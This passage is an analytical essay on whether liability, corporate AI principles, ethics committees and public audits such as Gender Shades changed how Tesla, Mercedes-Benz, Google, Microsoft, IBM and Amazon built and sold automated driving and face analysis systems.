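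| What Tesla did | Type of change | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended inattentive drivers and tightened attention checks | Software | Federal investigation |
| Enlarged and moved the alerts | Warning | Federal investigation |
| Released separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes | Software | NHTSA had raised both problems |
| Updated Smart Summon six times | Software | Minor collisions and a federal investigation |
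| Settled the Huang case for an undisclosed sum | Payment | Lawsuit |
| Dropped "Full Self-Driving Capability" and "Autopilot" | Name | State licensing case |

The table omits the verdict because no documented change to the software followed from it. The verdict came 20 months after the recall, so it cannot have caused the recall. Tesla was already facing lawsuits in 2023, including the one that led to this verdict, and they may have made it more willing to act, but the documented pressure for the recall came from NHTSA.

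### What Mercedes-Benz accepted

Mercedes-Benz says on its website that in Germany, liability for a crash while Drive Pilot is driving depends on the individual case and can fall on the driver, the vehicle's holder or the manufacturer. Drivers remain liable if they fail in their duty of care, for instance by ignoring a request to take over. The manufacturer may be liable for product defects, as it would be for a conventional car. Other accounts of Drive Pilot often go further and suggest that Mercedes-Benz agreed to take the blame for any crash while the system was driving. WardsAuto, for example, describes Level 3 as a system in which "the vehicle assumes legal responsibility for driving under specific conditions".

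Mercedes-Benz did give up a valuable defence, though. Tesla has mainly argued that the driver should have been watching the road, and Mercedes-Benz could hardly argue that about a driver it had told to look away.

The system also worked only within narrow limits. In the United States it ran only in California and Nevada, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), while in Germany its top speed later rose to 95 km/h, according to Carscoops. It could not engage in rain or at night, according to *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, a Particle.news summary of press coverage. Unlike Tesla, Mercedes-Benz enforced such limits in the car, as the Florida plaintiffs said Tesla should have.

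Mercedes-Benz may have kept the limits narrow because it would have to pay for mistakes. Its replacement system, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is consistent with this explanation, since it handles city traffic and lane changes but the driver is always responsible. UN rules have allowed Level 3 driving at up to 130 km/h since January 2023, so they don't explain why the German version stopped at 95.

But safety alone would justify much the same limits. If nobody is watching the road, the car has to handle problems by itself until the driver takes over, and WardsAuto reports that Level 3 will require backup systems for steering, braking and power that the replacement lacks. Mercedes-Benz attributed the lower American speed limit to pending regulatory approval. It also relaxed some restrictions without any apparent change in who was liable. In June 2025, for example, Mercedes-Benz USA (2025) announced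 a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones. Liability may have made the company more careful, but no published document shows that the company set the limits because of it.

Mercedes-Benz no longer offers Drive Pilot in the new S-Class. The company "temporarily scrapped" the system in January 2026, as Dnistran puts it in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. According to heise online's *Mercedes S-Class Facelift*, it will almost certainly not return in this generation of the car. Too few customers wanted a system with so many restrictions. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also mentions rising costs and supplier changes. The company says it is working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph.

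### Better design, or better excuses

The best argument that liability improves design is that companies can have to pay for misuse they could have foreseen. Tesla's computers had recorded McGee's strikeouts, and a jury could ask why the company had let him carry on. Mercedes-Benz says that its lawyers, engineers and ethics specialists work together from the start of development and translate traffic law into software requirements. It also says it is incorporating the German ethics commission's guidelines, but it doesn't name any requirement that came from them. If this account is accurate, the law influences the software long before anybody sues. However, the account is the company's own, and Renata Jungo Brüngger, the executive it quotes, sat on the commission.

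Lawsuits can also reveal facts that a company would rather keep private. The public knows about the 23 strikeouts because the case reached a federal judge. This is unusual, since courts often dismiss crash suits against Tesla and the company often settles others, according to Fortune (2025). Other engineers usually learn nothing from a settlement.

Companies also have mixed incentives to keep records. Data about misuse can help engineers fix a product, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. At the Benavides trial, there were suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash. Marquette University Law School mentions them in discussing the punitive award, which may discourage companies from losing evidence.

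Disclaimers are a carmaker's cheapest response to liability. Tesla's manual contained several pages of warnings, and the car displayed a reminder to keep hands on the wheel each time a driver switched on automatic steering. These warnings helped Tesla blame McGee for most of the crash, but they did not get him to watch the road. The verdict makes relying on disclaimers riskier when the victim is a bystander, though it will still work in most states when the victim is the driver.

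Benavides Leon died in April 2019, her family sued two years later, and the appeal was still pending more than seven years after the crash. By contrast, Uber rewrote its software within nine months of the death in Tempe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce fears that manufacturers will delay safety features because each one could give plaintiffs a reason to demand more. Mercedes-Benz did withdraw Drive Pilot, but reportedly because of cost, demand and regulation, not lawsuits.

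Some politicians share the Chamber's concern. A Florida bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. Electrek reports that it died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. Such a law would give companies less reason to write disclaimers, but also less reason to suspend a driver like McGee.

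## Company AI principles and the product decisions made under them

Courts and regulators pressured Tesla and Mercedes-Benz. A company that writes its own AI principles can act on them without outside pressure because it controls its products. Google is the best-documented case. It published its principles, reported how its staff applied them, and less than seven years later deleted the part that had drawn the most attention.

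### Project Maven and the text of 2018

In early 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition in April asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned in May (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*). Google then said it would not renew the contract. It published its AI principles the following week, on 7 June (*Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*).

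Google had therefore given up Maven before it published any rule against such work, mostly because of the protest. The protest accounts for less of the principles as a whole, because Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) dates the start of drafting to 2017. The protest may well have shaped the passage on weapons, but it is hard to be sure without seeing the earlier drafts.

Google described its seven principles as "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". They cover social benefit, unfair bias, safety, accountability, privacy, scientific standards and the prevention of harmful uses. Most of them leave the judgement to Google. Under the first, for example, it would go ahead with a project if it believed that the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks. A separate list named four kinds of AI that the company would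 not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so
- surveillance that breaks accepted international norms
- anything designed for a purpose that conflicts with human rights or international law

Google added that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, recruitment, and search and rescue. The principles may not have ruled out Maven. Software that picks out objects in drone footage can help someone aim a weapon, but a company could argue that the software's principal purpose is to save analysts time.

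Google withdrew because of its employees, but the Pentagon continued its drone footage programme. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

### How the reviews worked

By December 2018, Google had completed more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals, and most of them had passed. It started with about half a dozen full-time staff. By 2021 hundreds of employees took part in some way, and more than 19,000 had taken a course on the principles. A difficult proposal could go through three stages:

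1. The product team examined it first, with help from its own specialists in privacy, user experience and safety.
2. A central team or a committee for that part of the business assessed the possible benefits and harms under each principle. For Google Cloud's own products, this ended in a plan for bringing the product into line.
3. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a rotating group of senior executives, settled the hardest cases and set policies that applied to several products.

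Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, had a second committee for custom projects. According to Google, its members were four senior executives who all had to agree. Any one of them could therefore hold up a sale, at least until someone escalated the case, and few ethics staff elsewhere had that much power.

### What the committees refused

The best-known refusal came on 13 December 2018, when Google said that its cloud business would not yet offer a general-purpose face recognition API, an interface that lets customers build the technology into their own software. Engadget's *Google pledges to hold off on selling facial recognition technology* (2018) quotes the company contrasting itself with "some other companies". The contrast gives Google's account some weight, because competitors were selling similar technology. A Google Cloud committee had proposed the restriction,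 and the executive council had confirmed it.

Google Cloud later released a much narrower service that recognises celebrities, after several years of work and with the council's approval. This release is arguably a better example of influence on engineering than the original refusal, because the review affected the design of a product that customers could use.

A Reuters investigation, republished by Euronews as *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), describes further cases at Google, Microsoft and IBM. In September 2020 a financial company asked Google Cloud to build AI to assess people's creditworthiness. Google thought the market for such systems could grow to billions of dollars a year. But its committee on custom projects voted unanimously against the deal that October, because a system trained on past lending could repeat past discrimination. The committee also paused all similar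 deals until researchers found better ways to prevent this.

Google's own report traces the decision further back, to 2017, when staff identified credit as a concern. The product committee decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and again in mid-2020, and the report cites the principle on unfair bias as a reason. Google also turned down "many" of the custom credit projects it considered before the pause, according to the report, which implies that it did not turn down all of them. The two accounts also differ on who sat on the committee. Google's report describes four executives, while Reuters describes about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, though it may have counted advisers.

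The table includes the other decisions that the companies attributed to their reviews.

| Company | Proposal | Outcome | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | General-purpose face recognition | Withheld | Product decision |
| Google, 2018 | Research on reading lips from video | Continued, with clearer statements of its benefits and limits | Research only |
| Google, 2019–2020 | Credit scoring | Product rejected, then custom deals paused | Product decision |
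| Google, 2020 | New features that read emotions | Blocked | Product decision |
| Google, 2021 | Large language models | Research allowed, but no launch without a full review | Internal process |
| IBM, 2020 | Face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings | Refused | Product decision |
| Microsoft, 2021 | Software that imitates a person's voice | Released after more than two years of debate, with checks on consent and on buyers | Product decision |

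Reuters got its information from the executives in charge of AI ethics at the three companies, who had an interest in showing that their committees mattered. Still, Google gave up a chance to enter a market it wanted when it refused credit deals, so the decision was more than publicity. It is harder to establish what the principles contributed. Discrimination in lending is illegal in many countries, and a cautious legal department might have refused the deals without them.

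Nearly all of these are product decisions, and most concern products not yet in use. Companies seem to find it easier to block a new service than to withdraw an old one. Google's council blocked new emotion-reading features in 2020, but Google Cloud had since 2015 offered a service that sorted photographs of faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. A committee was still reviewing that service in 2021.

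Google's progress report also mentions changes that are closer to engineering. Staff had applied a tool for measuring fairness and a technique for reducing differences between groups to "a growing number of product use cases", which the report does not name. Google also developed Real Tone, which helps Pixel phone cameras and Google Photos represent a range of skin tones more accurately. But Google had been studying the fairness of algorithms since 2014 and had started a company-wide initiative on it in 2016, so this work began before the principles, though they may have helped it spread.

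### Microsoft withdraws emotion recognition

On 21 June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire features meant to infer emotional states from faces, and others that estimated attributes such as gender and age. Microsoft closed these features to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. It also began requiring customers to apply for permission to use face recognition, although anyone could still use software that only detects whether a picture contains a face.

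Microsoft said it made the changes to bring its products into line with its Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for building and releasing AI. According to Fortune (2022), the company had spent two years on the 27-page document. Microsoft said it dropped emotion recognition because experts did not agree on what an emotion is and because the link between expressions and feelings varied across regions, groups of people and situations. It also said customers could use the results to stereotype people or deny them services.

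Hill (2022) notes in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'* that activists and academics had raised concerns about face analysis software for years. Google had blocked new emotion-reading features two years earlier, partly because people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. The two companies had different principles but reached similar conclusions, which suggests that the criticism of emotion recognition mattered more than the wording of either company's principles. The Standard may have given Microsoft a reason and a deadline to act on that criticism.

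The withdrawal was also incomplete. *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that the promise to retire emotion recognition covered only Azure Face, one of the company's cloud services. Microsoft said it would keep using the retired features in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people, so it had restricted who could use the technology without deleting it.

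Microsoft announced one clear engineering change at the same time, a feature that warns customers about poor lighting, blur and awkward head angles. While working with customers, its staff had found that some errors they had blamed on unfairness came from dark or blurred photographs, a problem that may affect some groups more than others. The feature responded to a technical fault found in use, so the company would have had good reason to add it even without a Standard.

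### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications that it would not pursue. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) compared screenshots of the old page with the new one. Google replaced the list with a promise of "appropriate human oversight" and other measures to keep its work in line with international law and human rights (Jersey Evening Post, 2025). Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that AI had developed rapidly since 2018 and that democracies should lead its development. The privacy campaign group EPIC called the change a broken promise in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025).

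Google could make the change without outside approval because the pledge was not a contract or a law. It had written in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. The passage it dropped was the most specific part of the document. A ban on weapons can require a company to turn down business that a broad commitment to social benefit would almost always allow.

Google's military work then grew. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, one day after more than 580 employees signed a letter against such a deal. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* quotes a clause that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google cannot see what the military asks the models to do on these networks. The agreement reportedly permits "any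 lawful government purpose", a phrase that The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* traces to a single anonymous source.

The agreement could also require Google to remove technical safeguards from Gemini. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports the legal researcher Charlie Bullock's conclusion that Google would have to remove any safeguards that stopped the government from doing something lawful. If he is right, the contract gives the government more control over Gemini's safety settings than the 2018 principles gave the public.

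Google still had staff reviewing the ethics of military projects a year after it deleted the pledge they would once have cited. In February 2026 it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although it had advanced in the contest. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. This doesn't prove that the review caused the withdrawal, since both explanations could be true.

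Employees had less success in 2026 than in 2018. The letter gathered around 1,000 signatures, compared with roughly 4,000 on the Maven petition. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened the staff's position and that Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists they once used to organise. Google's competitors had accepted similar terms, except for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products.

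In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recounts that he fought the deal from inside Google's AI laboratory before leaving, and that Hassabis insisted the company's principles "haven't changed". In October, Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that another employee, Sofia Liguori, had resigned. There is no sign that either departure altered the contract.

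### An experiment with a code of ethics

Company decisions do not show whether a written code affects the engineers who read it. Hagendorff's main evidence that it does not is the experiment with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) code that McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill reported in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They asked students and professional developers to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. About half of each group read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code and saw a short version of it. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

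Each participant then considered 11 short scenarios and chose between two actions or answered "unsure". In one, a developer could either copy code onto a personal drive to work at home or stay late at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 who had seen the code of ethics would have stayed late, as would 32 of the 34 who had not. The researchers found no significant difference in any scenario between participants who had seen the code and those who had not. This did not change when they excluded two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page that described the company.

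The experiment could well have missed a modest effect. In a scenario about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others. With groups of about 50, a gap that large could easily be chance. By a rough calculation, the experiment would have reliably detected only gaps of about 27 percentage points or more. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the ACM's code adds to a general appeal to ethics, not whether any such appeal works.

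One scenario in the study by McNamara and colleagues resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned recognising the story, and none of them would have written the cheating software. According to the published counts, 12 of the other 44 students would have. The difference was statistically significant, and the researchers suggest that infamous examples might influence developers more than codes of ethics do.

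This evidence is weaker than the main experiment because knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal was not randomly assigned. Students who follow such news may already care more about honesty. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the researchers could not check whether the pattern held for working developers. This is worth checking because 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write the software.

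Hypothetical choices can't show what engineers do at work. Participants had no deadline, manager or colleagues to ask, and they could not suggest a third option. An experiment on individuals also can't detect effects that occur through an organisation, such as Google Cloud's refusal of credit deals.

### What ethics staff say about their work

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff. The main things the staff lacked were support from senior managers and the authority to require changes.

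Launch deadlines, employee incentives and reorganisations made the work of ethics staff harder. Teams working to launch dates often consulted them only after training a model, when changes were expensive. Companies rewarded employees for improving figures such as revenue or user numbers, while the benefits of avoiding harm were hard to measure. When ethics staff recommended tools for measuring fairness, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often nobody could tell them. Frequent reorganisations, which gave one intern three bosses in three months, also broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on.

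A director who did not work on ethics told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team, and that fairness problems rarely arose. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms, but it had not required him to consult the team.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) examined which arguments succeed, using interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. Bove (2023) reported cuts that March to the AI ethics teams at Microsoft and Amazon, and several of the people interviewed for the study lost their jobs before or after it.

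Ethics staff argued most effectively when they could cite the law. One participant said a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives. Some companies had whole teams working on fairness in advertising or on documenting their models, because legislation required it or soon might. Other ethics staff presented problems as product quality issues. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers, and instead offered to help them make a better product. Public crises also gave ethics staff more power, but usually only briefly.

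These arguments limited what ethics staff could achieve. A product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a fairness measure carried no near-term legal risk and clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it adopted. Work on problems that affected only a small group of users was also hard to justify. One applied scientist's team had three months to work on an important product before its launch, and the scientist was told that the team's findings would not change the plan.

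The same study nevertheless contains some of the best evidence that ethics work can change deployed systems. At the more advanced companies, product teams had to submit risk assessments and test results before a release, and ethics staff could insist on essential changes. Such release requirements count as engineering changes. In one dispute over a generative AI product, the product team kept a feature that the ethics team wanted to restrict, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Some companies also built fairness measures into their software for comparing product versions, although one participant admitted that getting people to act on the results was a separate problem.

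Both studies depend on the memories and opinions of people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements. Ethics staff may exaggerate the resistance they face or their own successes. Neither study names the products. However, the two research groups independently found much the same obstacles.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries for *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*. Product managers and the analysts who write requirements were generally more familiar with AI ethics principles than software testers were. This is a practical problem because testers are well placed to stop a faulty release. Managers and analysts also reported doing more to build ethical guidelines into development and documentation. But the survey relied on participants' own accounts of what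 they knew and did, and it did not measure whether their products had changed.

### Are principles empty?

Ali and colleagues summarise critics, including Brent Mittelstadt and Luke Munn, as arguing that principles are too vague and toothless to bring about change on their own. The interviews largely support this view, since ethics staff mostly got results by citing laws, product quality or an embarrassing crisis, and hardly ever by citing their company's principles. Google also dropped its weapons pledge when it no longer wanted to keep it.

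Principles can also give employees a reason to refuse and a procedure for doing so. McNamara and colleagues mention that earlier writers credited codes of ethics with providing a reason to refuse. At Google Cloud, a committee responsible for applying the principles had to approve a proposed credit deal, and in October 2020 it rejected the deal. The principles' vagueness was useful there, because nobody in 2018 could have listed every product that might one day be unfair.

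That argument depends on the committee having real power. Many of the ethics staff Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed could only advise, even though their companies had principles. A committee can also exist without a published list of principles. Microsoft set up its ethics committee in 2017, and Reuters attributes such committees to growing political and public scrutiny of AI. Public debate may therefore have had more effect by encouraging companies to create committees than through the principles themselves. Mittelstadt and Munn are right about principles that nobody has the authority to enforce, but their criticism is less convincing when a committee can stop a sale.

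Even a powerful committee controls only its own company. Bill Foster, a US congressman who had held hearings on algorithmic discrimination, told Reuters that regulation was necessary because companies asked to give up profits for the sake of society worry about their shareholders and competitors. Palantir's willingness to do the Maven work that Google would not supports his point. Outsiders also have trouble checking a committee's work, because competition limits what companies will publish about it. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought transparent, independent ethics committees might be the best solution but did not consider them realistic.

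## Gender Shades: a public audit of face analysis products

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that engineers often asked what fairness score they had to reach, and that nobody could tell them. In February 2018, two researchers published such scores for three face analysis products and named the companies that sold them. The scores were error rates, which engineers could try to lower. One of the researchers, Joy Buolamwini, was an MIT graduate student who had found that face analysis software did not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

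### How the audit worked

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested software that labels a photographed face male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold such software to developers for use in their own applications. The software does not identify people, a point Amazon later stressed. Its errors are easy to count because it has only two possible answers.

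A high score on the usual test sets could hide such errors. In a set that a US government agency released in 2015, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a product could mislabel all 22 and still score over 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries that elect many women and whose populations have mostly dark or mostly light skin. A dermatologist classified each face by the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers many shades.

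The table gives the share of each group that the products labelled wrongly in April and May 2017.

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Two of the products misidentified the gender of women with type VI skin, the darkest, about 47% of the time, according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*. Random guessing would be wrong about 50% of the time. Face++ labelled almost every darker-skinned man correctly, which suggests its problem was more specific than trouble with dark skin. A tendency to label dark faces male would produce this pattern.

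Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether poor photographs explained the differences in error rates, since the Rwandan and Senegalese portraits varied more in pose and lighting than the others. They looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in both respects and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made no errors on the men or lighter-skinned women in this group but mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women, a gap that image quality is unlikely to explain. The researchers accept that skin colour may not be the whole cause, because it may be correlated with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the companies' training data.

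### The repeat audit

The researchers sent the companies a copy of the paper, with the names removed, on 19 December 2017. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports a second audit, which ran the portraits through the products again in August 2018. This audit added Amazon, which sold its Rekognition software to police forces, and Kairos, a small face recognition company.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Everyone, 2017 | Everyone, 2018 |
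|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Named in the first study** | | | | |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| **Not named** | | | | |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |

All three named companies had released new versions by then. IBM did so 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii did so on consecutive days in late June. But every company's product still had its highest error rate on darker-skinned women. By a rough calculation, their share of IBM's errors rose from about 60% in 2017 to about 80% in 2018, because IBM had reduced errors faster for everyone else.

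The 2018 error rates leave out faces that the software failed to detect, so they don't measure the fault that first drew Buolamwini to the subject.

### What the companies said they changed

Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT News that the new model used half a million images with "balanced types" and a different underlying neural network. Microsoft said it had cut error rates for men and women with darker skin by up to 20 times. It expanded its training data to do this, according to Inquirer Technology's *Microsoft improves facial recognition tech to better recognize darker skin tones* (2018). In the repeat audit, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women fell about fourteenfold, which broadly supports its claim. Megvii said little in English about what it had done.

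These were engineering changes to deployed systems, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned the audit when they announced them. Outsiders also measured the result.

The remedy raised a problem of consent. IBM later released a research database of a million faces, informed by its relationship with Buolamwini, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019). IBM took the pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Jobin and colleagues had pointed out this tension between diverse data and personal control in the principles documents.

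### Whether the audit caused the improvement

In February 2018 Puri said IBM had been working on the new model for "roughly eight to nine months" and that it "isn't specifically a response to her paper". IBM would then have started around June 2017, half a year before it received the audit's results. Puri might have preferred to suggest that IBM had found the fault itself, but if his account was accurate, the audit cannot explain why IBM built the model. The audit could still have affected how IBM tested the model and when the company released it, because Puri said IBM had deliberately addressed Buolamwini's questions and her benchmark.

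Microsoft's case is complicated in a different way, because its engineers could have learned about the problem from a colleague as well as from the newspapers. Timnit Gebru did the work as a graduate student at Stanford but had joined Microsoft's research division by the time the study appeared.

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is the best evidence that the audit mattered. In August 2018, their error rates resembled those of the companies named in the audit 15 months earlier. If errors had been falling at the same pace across the industry, Amazon and Kairos should also have had low error rates by then. However, nobody had run the test on either company's product in 2017, so both might have improved a great deal from a worse starting point.

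Raji and Buolamwini chose Amazon because police used its software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first study, so the selection was not random. Kairos was much smaller than IBM or Microsoft and may have lacked the money to collect a better dataset. But it had clearly heard the criticism and taken it seriously, and its product still mislabelled 22.5% of darker-skinned women. One small company is weak evidence, but its result fits the idea that publishing a company's errors next to a competitor's is more effective than general criticism.

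The companies may also have tuned their products to the test. The researchers had not released the test set, but the portraits were on parliamentary websites and the paper explained how to assemble them. IBM built its own version of the set. If a company trained its model on these portraits, or on very similar ones, its score would improve more than its product did. Official portraits are also easy to analyze because the subjects face the camera in decent light. Testing the products on new photographs with the same mix of people would have shown whether the companies had tuned them to the test.

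The audit probably sped up the changes at Microsoft and Megvii and gave IBM a target for a model it was already building. The evidence that the audit affected engineering is much stronger than the evidence that the trolley debate did.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the findings in January 2019. Matt Wood, its general manager of artificial intelligence, gave the company's reasons in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Biometric Update reported Buolamwini's answers in *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

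| Amazon's objection | Buolamwini's reply |
|---|---|
| Labelling a face male or female is a different technology from the face recognition that police use to match photographs | Any system that analyses faces needs checks for harmful bias, and police can use gender labels to narrow a search |
| The researchers did not say what confidence threshold they used, and Amazon recommends 99% for police work | Software can report high confidence in a wrong answer, and users often keep the default settings |
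| They tested an old version, which Amazon had significantly improved in November 2018 | Some customers go on using old versions |
| Amazon's own test on more than 12,000 images found no significant difference in accuracy between six ethnic groups | Amazon disclosed too little about the images for anyone to judge the result |

Amazon was right that error rates for gender labels don't measure how accurately a system matches faces. But the concern about unequal accuracy across groups proved justified for much of the industry. In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, reported on 189 face recognition algorithms. When checking whether two photographs showed the same person, many produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Those results may not apply to Rekognition, which Amazon said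 nobody could download for testing outside its own cloud.

The objection about confidence also has some merit. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, made the same objection in *Note to Press* (2019). IBM's results show how much a confidence threshold can change the error rate. The company reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its version of the test, against 17% in the repeat audit, because it counted only answers with at least 99% confidence. But a threshold does not help people whose faces score below it. Buolamwini and Gebru had found that IBM's confidence scores were lowest for darker-skinned women, so these women would probably be the most likely to get no answer.

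The effect of Amazon's recommendation also depended on customers following it. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, told Gizmodo, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold." It later said that it used the software only to generate leads and that officers made the decisions.

Amazon's own test is hard to evaluate because the company compared ethnic groups and gave no separate figure for African American women, the closest match to the group in the audit. Amazon also said that it could not reproduce the researchers' results and that they had not accepted its offers to work together.

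### The pauses in police sales

Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told a congressional committee that authoritarian governments could abuse face analysis however accurate it was, and asked Congress to halt police adoption until it had passed suitable rules. San Francisco had just banned its own agencies from using face recognition. Civil rights groups, employees and shareholders had already urged Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police, but the company continued to do so.

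In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies announced restrictions on face recognition within four days. IBM left the general face recognition market and shut down the service that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face recognition for a year. Microsoft repeated that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law governed it, so its announcement may not have ended any sales. Google had withheld its general-purpose service since 2018, so it had nothing comparable to pause.

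MIT News collects press reports that credit Gender Shades with a part in these decisions, including one from Quartz that calls it the inspiration for IBM's exit. The audit had given critics of the technology their best-known statistics. But Amazon had known its own results for more than a year before it acted, 16 days after Floyd's death. The protests explain the timing far better than the audit does, and the companies already knew from the previous two years of campaigns what critics wanted them to concede.

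The restrictions have lasted in different forms. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft wrote its ban on use by American police into the terms of its face service, and in 2022 it began withdrawing gender labels. IBM's exit was narrower than it had sounded, because in 2023 the company took on a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers. None of the three has to announce a change of policy, so outsiders cannot easily confirm what each would sell to a police force in 2026. Police could still buy face recognition from specialist suppliers that had not promised to restrict sales.

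## Toxicity filters and feed ranking at Google and Facebook

In 2017 Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective, a free service for publishers and developers that scores how "toxic" a written comment is. They could use the scores to hide comments or to decide which ones a moderator should read first. Roberts (2017) reports in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* that Perspective helped the New York Times open about ten times as much of its site to comments. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). People could test Perspective by typing a sentence and reading the result, whereas the Gender Shades audit required more than a thousand portraits and a dermatologist.

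### Sentences that scored as toxic

In 2017 *Wired* used Perspective's scores to map the most toxic online commenters in the United States. Vermont came out worst. Jessamyn West, a librarian there, tried the tool and found that it penalised people for saying who they were. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87% for toxicity, while "I am a man" scored very low. Engadget's own tests included "I am a black trans woman with HIV" (77%) and "People will die if they kill Obamacare" (95%). Jigsaw replied that the tool was a work in progress and that it expected false positives.

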